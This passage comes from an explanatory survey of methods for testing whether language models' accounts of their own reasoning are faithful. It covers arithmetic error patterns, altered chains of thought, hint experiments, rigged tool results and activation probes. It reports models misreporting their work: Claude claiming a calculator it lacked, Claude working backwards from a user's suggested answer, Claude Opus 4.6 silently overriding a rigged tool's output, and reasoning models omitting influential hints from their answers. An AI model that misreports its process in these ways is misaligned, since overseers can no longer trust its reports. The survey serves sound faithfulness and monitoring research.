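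Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed a different pattern. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7 percent had the same parity as the correct digit, meaning both were odd or both were even. Random guessing would give 44.4 percent, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. When the correct digit was 6, for example, the model was much more likely to write 4 or 8 than 5 or 7. By contrast, 64 percent of the errors in the ten-thousands column and 85 percent in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which changes the parity.

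If the model reported using long multiplication, forgotten carries would not easily explain its wrong tens digits. Forgetting the carry from the units preserves the parity of the tens digit only if that carry is even. Of the 58 ordered pairs of digits whose product gives a carry, 26 give an even one, so forgotten carries would preserve parity less than half the time. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the network represents a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. This would fit the neurons with a period of 2 that researchers found in Llama's addition, but the error pattern alone cannot confirm it.

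The pattern also varies between models. Parity matched in 69.5 percent of wrong tens digits in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, but about as often as chance in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. Yet Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate overall than Qwen3.5-2B, at 60.8 percent against 56.4 percent. An examiner therefore needs errors from the model that gave the report, not from another model with similar accuracy.

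### One procedure or several

Errors come from the inputs a model gets wrong, and it may use another method on those it gets right. One sign of such switching is an irregular decline in accuracy as problems get longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a formula for what this decline should look like on long, repetitive tasks if the method stays the same. They assume that small errors in attention build up with length and that the answer goes wrong once their total passes a threshold. Accuracy a on a problem of length c is then

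a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) ÷ Γ(q/2)

where γ is the lower incomplete gamma function and Γ the ordinary gamma function. The parameter r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is then 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted well in most cases, including ordinary addition by Flash and DeepSeek, but failed completely when Pro did it. They suspect that Pro used different algorithms for different lengths, which would violate the formula's assumption that a model uses a single method.

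To check, they wrote a new prompt that required the models to split each number into a list of digits, combine the digits in a fixed way and write down every intermediate result. The prompt avoided the word "addition" so that it wouldn't trigger methods the models had already learned. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

This supports the idea that Pro had been switching methods, but it does not show which ones. The new prompt also changed the wording and made the model write out more steps, either of which could have made its accuracy more regular. A good fit does not identify the algorithm either, since the same formula fits tasks as different as reversing a list and solving the Tower of Hanoi. If Pro does switch, an accurate description of how it adds two ten-digit numbers might not apply to forty-digit numbers, so the examiner would have to test the description on numbers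 of the length it covers.

A model may not follow a procedure even when it is told to. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models two numbers and a list of simple arithmetic steps, each using earlier results. Across 55,000 problems, the models' first answer was correct on average 63 percent of the time with 5 steps and 20 percent with 95. Some of this decline came from outputs with no answer in the required format. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

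With longer procedures, more models also wrote out fewer steps than the prompt prescribed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often answered almost immediately, without writing any intermediate steps. If a model did this and then reported carrying out every step, the missing text would not prove the report false, because the network can do some work internally. The evidence against the report would be stronger for a long procedure in which each step depends on the previous one, because a single forward pass may not be deep enough to complete it.

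### Strategy fingerprinting

A different test does not require any errors, but it does require access to the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, used these probabilities to look for a model's preferred way of multiplying. They compared three strategies:

- Column multiplication works digit by digit, so 47 × 36 becomes 47 × 6 plus 47 × 30, with carries.
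- Decomposition splits a number into parts, such as 40 × 36 plus 7 × 36.
- Rounding starts from a nearby round number and corrects the result, so 49 × 51 becomes 50² − 1.

For each strategy h, they wrote several short openings to a solution, such as "start with the ones digits" for column multiplication. They then placed each opening after the problem and measured how unexpected the model found it. For an opening with tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is

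ℓ(h) = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁ | problem) + … + log p(x_T | problem, x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

From this they subtracted the loss of a neutral opening, which stated only that the problem would be solved step by step. The difference, Δℓ(h), is negative if the model gives the strategy's opening a higher average probability per token than the neutral one. A value of −0.5 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 1.6 times as high for the strategy's opening.

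The test needs problems that suit different strategies. Balter and colleagues collected 1,000, using formulas that estimate how many digit operations each strategy would take, and kept only those where one strategy clearly needed the fewest. Rounding takes the fewest operations for 49 × 51, decomposition for 47 × 60 and column multiplication for 87 × 96. They reported results for two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on 144 problems set aside for testing.

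Decomposition had the lowest loss on average in both models, whether the problem appeared as text or an image. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the values for text were −0.51 for decomposition and −0.44 for both rounding and columns. In the 235-billion-parameter model, they were +1.47 for decomposition, +1.88 for rounding and +2.34 for columns, so the neutral opening was more likely than any of the three.

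These preferences did not vary much with the problem. The strategy the test picked was the one that took the least work in 28.5 to 34.0 percent of cases, and picking one of the three at random would match in about 33 percent. Balter and colleagues rewrote the openings in a different style and found that the match rates changed by no more than three percentage points. They take this to mean that the test measures more than familiar wording, but rates near chance could easily have stayed there anyway. In the smaller model, the loss for text also varied more between paraphrases of the same strategy (standard deviation 0.39) than between the averages for different strategies.

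A more basic objection is that the test may measure which explanation a model is likely to write, rather than which computation it performs. A model trained on many worked examples of decomposition will assign that opening a high probability even if its network multiplies in some other way. The same training could make it report decomposition afterwards, so the loss and the report would both wrongly indicate decomposition. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly read out the model's internal algorithm. In another test, the models almost always gave a correct intermediate step a lower loss than a plausible wrong one for all three strategies, so recognising a strategy's steps does not show that a model uses it.

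To connect the strategies to the model's internals, Balter and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of changes to a network's weights. Each adapter learned from roughly 850 written solutions that used one strategy. They compared the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the smaller model, the similarity averaged 0.11 between adapters for different strategies and was 0.26 between adapters trained on the same strategy from different random starting points. In the larger model, the figures were 0.04 and 0.15.

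These figures are evidence that the differences between the strategies' adapters are not merely random. But the adapters were trained on written solutions, and learning to write three kinds of solution could require different changes even if the network still multiplied in the same way. Across 432 comparisons per model, the adapters corrected one answer and made 113 correct answers wrong in the smaller model, and corrected four and made 117 wrong in the larger. Balter and colleagues infer that the original models do better by choosing between strategies than they would with any single one. However, a control adapter that learned only the general style of a written solution also made answers worse far more often than better, so the losses may instead have come from the training itself disrupting the models' multiplication.

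Wrong answers could provide more direct evidence. Someone who rounds 49 × 51 to 50 × 50 and forgets the correction gets 2,500 instead of 2,499, while someone who splits 47 × 36 into 40 × 36 and 7 × 36 and forgets the second part gets 1,440 instead of 1,692. If a model reported one of these strategies but its errors regularly matched the other, its report would be doubtful even for the problems it answered correctly.

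### Whether a report helps an observer predict the model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the predictive value of explanations, or simulatability, with a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score compares the observer's accuracy in the two conditions:

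NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, they provide a third of the possible improvement, so NSG is 33 percent. A score of 0 means the explanations do not help, and a negative score means they mislead the observer.

The researchers applied the measure to 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five other language models as observers. Each question was a choice between two options, such as whether or not a patient has heart disease. In most pairs, the second question came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent across the 18 models, so every model's explanations helped on average.

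In the ten models for which the paper reports a rate, between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations were seriously misleading, leaving all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, which contradicted that principle and exposed the explanation as misleading.

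NSG cannot expose a false procedure report if the claimed procedure gives the same output as the actual one on every test question. An observer who trusts the report will use the claimed procedure to predict the output and get it right, so the false report earns as much credit as a true one. This would happen with the model that sums by the formula but reports keeping a running total. If the observer already knows that the model always gets such sums right, the observer's accuracy without the report is 100 percent, so the denominator of NSG is zero and the score is undefined.

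A false report can even score higher than a true one. The false description of carrying the 1 would give most people a practical way to work out 27 + 48, but a description of Claude's estimate near 92 and its features for particular digits would not.

The researchers replaced a model's explanation with one written without access to its internals, by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For Claude 4.5 models, NSG fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 percent. The largest drop, for GPT-5 models, was from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. The differences were consistent, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that others lack. But most of the gain came from explanations any capable model could have written after seeing the question and the answer.

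Simulatability can still test a procedure report if the new inputs include some on which the procedures behave differently and the observer predicts the model's actual output, including its mistakes. Someone who read that Mistral-7B looked one column ahead would expect it to fail fairly often on sums like 256 + 142, while someone who read that it carried from right to left would wrongly expect it to fail more often on sums like 252 + 163.

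## Changing the written steps, the hints and the tool results

Two procedures that normally give the same answer may give different ones if an examiner changes what the model reads as it works. Suppose a model reports summing the numbers from 1 to 100 with a running total, and its written steps have reached 1,275 after adding 50. The examiner changes this to 1,285 and lets the model continue. If the model is working from the written total, it will finish at 5,060, but if it is using the formula for the sum, it will still give 5,050. The examiner can change a hint in the question or the output of a tool in the same way.

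### Four ways to alter a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model in four ways. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the model's chains averaged four sentences.

The simplest alteration is to truncate the chain. The researchers cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked for an answer each time. If the model already gives the answer it would give after the full chain, the remaining sentences don't affect the answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. To combine the results from all the cuts, the researchers plotted how often the answer matched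 the full-chain answer, with the amount of the chain kept on the horizontal axis, and measured the area above the curve. This area is 0 if the answer never changes. It was 0.44 for AQuA and 0.02 for the easiest science questions.

In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question asked what share of a fictional people own at least four televisions, given that 30 percent own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The answer is 0.3 × 0.24, or 7.2 percent. When the mistake changed 24 to 20, the model wrote 6 percent, which is 0.3 × 0.2. This is better evidence for the claimed procedure than a change to an arbitrary answer would be. The ranking of the eight tasks was almost the same as with truncation.

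The third test replaced the whole chain with rows of dots to check whether the model benefited merely from having more text to process. Accuracy did not improve, so extra processing alone did not explain why chains helped this model. The model could still have done unreported work while reading meaningful text. Other models may also be able to use filler. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens served as computation steps.

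Finally, a model that could not see the question paraphrased the beginning of each chain, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the wording did not contain hidden information. The researchers paraphrased only the beginning because the original model almost always states its answer near the end, and a paraphrase of that part would have given it the answer.

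### What an unchanged answer means

If altering the text changes the answer, the answer depends on the text, but not necessarily in the way the text describes. So an examiner should predict the new answer in advance, as with 5,060 for the running total.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have settled on its answer before writing anything, but it may also have carried out the missing steps internally, or noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it. In one of Lanham and colleagues' addition problems, the model worked out 264 + 964 by adding 900 to 264 and then adding 64. If it could also give 1,228 without writing these steps, it might still be adding the hundreds first internally. Or it might use the written steps when they are present and manage without them otherwise. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is fixed can still be faithful.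 An unchanged answer removes one reason to believe the report, but it doesn't prove the report false.

Measuring how much a chain improves accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil service exams, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on the chain more than they did on any other task except AQuA. The chain evidently changed many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better.

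Unchanged answers are also more common in more capable models. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. When models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, Lanham and colleagues likewise found that a change was less likely for larger models and easier sums. Models can now solve many more problems without writing anything down than they could in 2023, so an examiner needs harder problems to see the answer depend on the chain. Results on harder problems may not apply to easy ones, for which the model may use another method.

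### Reading a finished chain and writing a new one

In the television example, the answer of 6 percent was not among the options, so the altered chain ended by naming choice C, 4.67 percent. When asked for a final answer, the model gave C, but a model that skipped the arithmetic and copied the last line would have done the same.

Garcia measured how much this copying can distort such experiments. He used solutions to school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection, each ending with "The answer is" and a number. He introduced errors into the first, middle or last third of each solution, for example by changing a plus to a minus or raising a number by one. A model then read the question and the finished solution and gave its answer.

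Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, was right 97 percent of the time when given intact solutions and 6 percent when given only the question. Errors in the first or middle third of the solution had almost no effect, but errors in the last third reduced accuracy to 21 percent. That drop appears to come mostly from the answer line rather than the reasoning steps near the end. When Garcia removed the answer line and left all the reasoning in place, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points instead of 76.

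The pattern reversed on 60 artificial problems whose solutions don't restate the answer at the end. Errors in the first third cut the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80 to 3 percent, while errors in the last third cut it only to 70 percent. Which end of the chain appeared important in this test therefore depended on how the solutions were laid out.

Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems for each combination. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer at these rates:

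| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Steps with errors | 95% | 2% |

Errors in the steps had little effect when the answer line was correct. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2 to 40 percent, so the model did not ignore the reasoning altogether. But it still gave the wrong answer from the answer line in 56 percent of the cases where all the steps were correct.

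Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59 percent of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but only 2 percent when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. It followed a more forceful wrong ending every time. Who wrote the chain made little difference. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69 percent of the time after its own reasoning and 63 percent after reasoning from the benchmark. Size did make a difference, as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line in only 1 percent of cases. Garcia tested nothing larger, and the leading models may not have this weakness on problems of this kind.

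In these experiments, the models read a finished chain. To test whether the steps matter while a model is writing them, Garcia had two of the Qwen models solve 200 problems, stopping them after each step to ask for the answer.

| Point at which the model had to answer | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| After one step | 2% | 2% |
| After two steps | 14% | 8% |
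| After three steps | 27% | 14% |
| After the whole chain | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, each model could correctly answer only about 4 percent of the problems it eventually solved. Both models needed their written steps to solve these problems, but when they read a finished chain, they often ignored correct steps and followed a wrong last line.

A procedure report describes how the model first reached its answer, so the relevant test is to alter a step while the model is still writing its chain, before any answer appears in the text, and let it continue. If an examiner instead plants errors in the finished chain and the answer stays the same, the model may just be copying the last line, and its report of having worked through the steps could still be true.

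The reading test is useful for a different kind of report, a model's claim that it has checked a solution. An examiner can keep the steps correct, change the final line and ask for a check. If the model approves the solution and says it verified that the answer follows from the steps, either the claim is false or the check was poor. Garcia's models were asked only for an answer, so their errors do not show how often models would fail this test.

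Garcia recommends that anyone altering finished chains measure how often the model is right from the question alone, record where the chain states its answer, and test the beginning, middle and end separately. The first check matters because errors anywhere in the chain will not affect a model that can answer from the question alone.

### Hints that change the answer

A hint experiment changes the question instead of the reasoning. The researcher adds a cue that favours one answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it, as Eftekharizadeh did with the sentence about an expert's choice. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. For each question, all six kinds of hint pointed to the same wrong option. One attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another claimed the model had chosen it in an earlier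 conversation, and a third placed it in a fake answer key.

Young counted a hint as influential only if adding it made the model switch to the suggested option. For those cases, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of cases overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were least likely to acknowledge a hint about their own earlier answer (35.5 percent) and most likely to acknowledge one that came from unauthorised access to an answer key (79.4 percent).

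The best-known earlier figures are lower. Young reports that Chen and colleagues, in 2025, found acknowledgement rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. R1 reached 74.8 percent in Young's experiment, which used more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. The rate also depends on the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 68.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 98.9 percent with a combination of keyword matching and three other models. A difference in rates between two studies is therefore weak evidence that one model is more open than another.

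Whether a researcher finds mentions of the hint also depends on which text they search. Young searched the reasoning and the final response separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor". On average, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts contained such words, but only 28.6 percent of the final responses did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though final responses are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out many other things. Either way, someone who reads only the response will usually not learn about the hint.

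A more serious limitation for procedure reports is that hint experiments count only changed answers. In Young's study, the models gave 29,880 answers after reading one of the five hints that added text to the question, and switched to the suggested option in 10,276 cases, or 34 percent. Only those cases counted toward the acknowledgement rate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also scores only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. This restriction is sensible because without a switch there is no sign that the hint had any effect. But it excludes cases where the hint points to the answer the model would have given anyway, and the model copies it and then describes a calculation it did not use.

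An experiment by Cornish and Rogers, which Young summarises, comes closer to that case. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent. R1 may often have used the helpful hints without saying so, but it may also have solved many of the puzzles without needing them. The acknowledgement rates are consistent with both explanations.

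### Varying the suggested answer

An examiner can tell them apart by changing the hint several times. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that added 36 and 59. They compared three written calculations, computing an attribution graph for each.

In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was 0.8. The graph showed that it had reached this by finding the square root of 64, so this part of its chain of thought was faithful.

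The second is the cosine episode mentioned earlier. Claude needed cos(23423), which it cannot work out directly, and wrote that it was using a calculator. It had no calculator, so the claim was false regardless of what happened inside the network. The researchers concluded from the graph that Claude was probably guessing, but they acknowledge that the graph may have missed something. For example, Claude could have improved its guess by using the fact that the cosine of a random number is most likely to be near 1 or −1.

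The third case also required cos(23423), which Claude then had to multiply by 5, but this time the person said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote a cosine of about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, as if it had found the cosine first. The graph showed that Claude had instead divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Claude became less likely to write 0.8. The real cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader making a rough check might not notice anything wrong.

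Let s be the suggested answer and m the intermediate value that the model writes before multiplying by 5. The two ways of working predict:

forward: m is the same for every s

backward: m = s ÷ 5

Suppose someone asks for 5 × √0.64 and correctly suggests 4. Working forwards gives √0.64 = 0.8, and working backwards from the suggestion gives 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so the written solutions can be identical. A wrong suggestion exposes the difference. If the suggestion is 3, working forwards still gives 0.8, but working backwards gives 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

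Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answer in both the square root and cosine problems. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the person had suggested. In the square root problem, Claude always found the root of 64 to be 8 and finished with the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself. These responses agree with the graphs, and anyone who can prompt the model could obtain such responses without looking inside it.

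The test can still mislead if a model treats suggestions differently depending on how plausible they are. It might copy 4 because 4 looks right but do the calculation when someone suggests 3. The examiner would then see the model calculate on the altered question and wrongly assume it did the same on the original. Using several suggestions, some of them only slightly wrong, reduces this risk. If the model's answer matches the suggestion every time, a report of independent calculation is hard to defend.

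The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, so these cases, like the 36 + 59 example, do not show how common the behaviour is. The researchers also could not tell from their graphs why Claude used the suggestion.

### Claims to have used a tool

Many models can use calculators, run code and search the web. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, and separate software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Developers can keep a log of these exchanges. If a model writes "I ran the code" and the log contains no such request, the claim is false. The log can also show that the code failed or returned something other than what the model reported.

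A log cannot show that the model used a tool's result. Suppose a model works out the correct answer internally, calls a calculator, receives the same number and reports that its answer came from the calculator. The log contains the call and a matching result, but the model might have given the same answer if the calculator had returned a different number.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes behaviour of this kind, which Anthropic researchers observed while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Claude called the tool, received 492 and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

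The answer was correct, but the response misrepresented what the tool had returned. The mismatch was visible because the tool's result had been rigged. A working tool would also have returned 491, and nothing in the answer or the log would have given reason for doubt.

To find the source of the 491, the researchers first used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into English. Its descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that number. An attribution graph then supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while Claude was reading the problem. Its final answer drew on both its earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the earlier result.

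The graph makes it harder to say what a true report would have been if the tool had worked properly. Claude took in the tool's output, and an output of 491 would have pushed towards the same answer as its own calculation. "I used the tool" might then have been partly true, but "my answer came from the tool" would have left out the stronger influence, Claude's own calculation.

The English descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Claude wrote the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a reason for caution about this evidence. These autoencoders are trained to produce descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activations, and such a description can still be wrong about what the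 activations do. The graph independently supports the claim about the earlier calculation, but not the claim that the model registered the discrepancy.

The prompt may also have contributed. Hidden instructions told Claude that, for security reasons, the user could not see the tool's output, but also told it to report results accurately. One conversation under those conditions is not enough to estimate how often the model ignores its tools in ordinary use.

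### Changing what the tool returns

The rigged calculator is an instance of a general test. Let r be the value that a tool returns, and let g be the steps that the model says it applied to that value. The examiner replaces r with a different value r′ and compares the new answer with two predictions:

if the model used the result as it says: answer = g(r′)

if the answer came from elsewhere: answer = the same as before

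For example, suppose a model reports that it looked up a price of €50 and added 20 percent tax to get €60. If the lookup returns €55 instead, the answer should be €66. An answer of €60 would suggest that the model took the price from memory or another source. An answer of €65 would show that it used the lookup but did not add 20 percent. It may have added a fixed €10, which also gives €60 when the price is €50.

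The model may also write that the result looks wrong. That shows it read the result, which supports a report that it used the tool as a check, but not a report that the answer came from the tool. In the rigged-calculator case, Claude neither followed the altered result nor mentioned it, so a claim that it had checked its answer with the tool would have had little support.

A small change makes a fairer test than a large one. A model that normally relies on its calculator might reject a result of 4,910 if the answer is obviously in the hundreds, and an examiner could mistake this for a habit of ignoring the tool. The model would have little reason to reject 492 unless it had worked out the exact answer itself.

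An examiner could avoid the problem by choosing a task where the model cannot know the result in advance, such as reading a random number from a file. If the model's answer matches the number, the model has read the file. But the examiner learns little from this about easy arithmetic, which the model can do without a tool. To test a report about a sum like the one in the rigged-calculator case, the examiner has to alter the tool's result on sums of that kind.

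## Reading intermediate results from a model's activations

The steps of a procedure produce intermediate results. A model that sums the numbers from 1 to 100 with a running total should reach 4,950 just before 5,050. One that uses the formula should reach 10,100 and then halve it. An examiner can look for these values in the model's activations even if the model doesn't write them down. The examiner can also note the order in which they appear, from lower to higher layers within a forward pass or from token to token along a chain of thought.

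### Training a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to read one quantity from activations. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to look for carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and correctly added 97 percent of pairs of numbers with one to six digits. For the carry out of the units column, Yan wrote 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers, half of which produce that carry. The model read each sum up to the equals sign, and Yan recorded the activations at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. At each layer, a probe multiplies the numbers in the activation, h₁ to h_d, by learned weights and adds a constant:

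score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A positive score means "carry" and a negative score means "no carry". Training adjusts the weights and the constant on 80 percent of the sums, without changing the model. The other 20 percent are the test set.

The probe has to be tested on new sums because it could fit even randomly assigned labels in training. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers at each position, so the probe has more weights than training examples. It also has to do better than guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time for a carry and about 10 percent for a digit.

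### Decoding a hidden state into words

A probe finds only the quantity that the examiner trained it to find, whereas the logit lens needs neither training nor a guess about what to look for. A language model multiplies its last layer's output by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's output, which shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped there. This works well for values that have their own token, as 579 does in Llama 3, but less well for a carry, which the model doesn't normally write.

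Two related methods are the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt so that the model describes the activation's content in words.

For chains of thought, researchers also cut the chain short and ask the model for its answer, as in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. This method, called forced answering, works for any type of answer and uses the model's own layers instead of a separate classifier. But it gives the model a few more forward passes and pushes it to produce an answer it might not otherwise have computed. A probe doesn't alter the model's run, so agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either result alone.

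### When carries and digits appear in addition

Yan's results for Llama give an approximate timetable for a single forward pass:

| Quantity | Layer at which it became readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the sum (larger number first, smaller first, or a number plus itself) | By 14, for four-digit numbers |
| Carries from the units, tens and hundreds | By 19 |
| Exact sum, within a group of ten such as 500 to 509 | By 19 |
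| Individual digits of the answer | After 28 |
| Answer token ranked first by the logit lens | 23 to 31, most often 30 |

For 347 + 285, column addition would produce a 2 and a carry, then a 3 and another carry, and finally a 6. The order in which values become readable in the activations partly fits this. The carries are readable before the digits of the answer and become harder to read after about layer 20, as one might expect once the network no longer uses them.

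However, there is little sign that the model works from right to left. If it did, the units digit should be available before the tens column produces its carry, but the probes read all three carries well before the digits. Probe accuracy for the units, tens and hundreds carries did peak in the expected order, at about layers 18, 19 and 19 to 20, but such small differences are weak evidence.

The digits may also be present before the layer where the digit probes first detect them. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe that tells them apart at layer 19 must be using information about that digit. Yan trained those probes on 400 examples of each sum, whereas the digit probes had only 1,000 problems to cover all ten digits. That may have been too few to learn the form the digits take in earlier layers.

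Being able to read carries from Llama's activations doesn't show that Llama adds by carrying either. Suppose an activation contains the last digits of the two numbers, u and v. A probe can give each a weight of 1 and add a constant of −9.5, so that its score is positive whenever u + v is at least 10. It would detect every carry from the units even if the network never computed one. The carry from the hundreds is even easier to detect. It occurs whenever the sum is 1,000 or more, so a good estimate of the sum would reveal most cases. A network that adds by two paths, as Claude appeared to for 36 + 59, could therefore pass both tests. Yan acknowledges that the probes do not establish that the model uses these values or follows a carrying procedure.

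### Early commitment on easy and hard questions

In a chain of thought, the value to look for may be the final answer. In early commitment, a model's answer is already fixed while it is still writing reasoning steps. If a model reports that it chose option B by going through all four options, but had settled on B before writing about any of them, the written comparison did not produce the choice.

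Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for early commitment in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways: using probes trained on its activations, forcing it to answer, and giving the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This text monitor could name an option or reply that the reasoning had not yet indicated one.

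Ordinary linear probes, which read one token's activation, did little better than guessing on MMLU. Their best accuracy was 31.85 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the team works. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier position, averaged 87.98 percent over the whole chain. The answer was in the activations throughout, but not reliably at any one position, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent.

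On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how fast each internal method's accuracy rose along the chain with how fast the monitor's did. A difference near zero between the two rates means that the written reasoning and the internal answer developed at the same pace.

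| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. Model size also mattered. In the smallest of the tested models trained on R1's outputs, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance even on MMLU. A weak model can evidently need written reasoning for a question that a strong model answers with hardly any.

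In 215 of 522 MMLU chains by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90 percent confident of the final answer from start to finish. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured the answer that was right for an older version of the language, then switched to a different option at about the point where R1 wrote about the difference between versions.

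The researchers call chains of the first kind performative, though Goodfire adds that the word is not meant to imply deception. If a model reports that its written comparison led to the answer, the finding is evidence against that report. It is weaker evidence against a report that the model compared the options, because the model could have done that internally while reading the question.

### The point at which an answer settles

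Many questions do need a written chain, and Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in those chains where the need ends. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, and excluded any chain where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded p_i, the probability of the model's preferred answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

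i* = the i for which p_i − p_{i−1} is greatest

If the probability is 0.10 before the first sentence and 0.12, 0.15, 0.91 and 0.93 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence because it brings the largest increase. Real chains often had a similar single large jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the chain in Gemma, depending on the task, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. The model family affected its position more than the task did, whereas Boppana and colleagues had emphasised difficulty. The results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues had removed the easiest questions for each model, which are the most likely to show commitment from the start.

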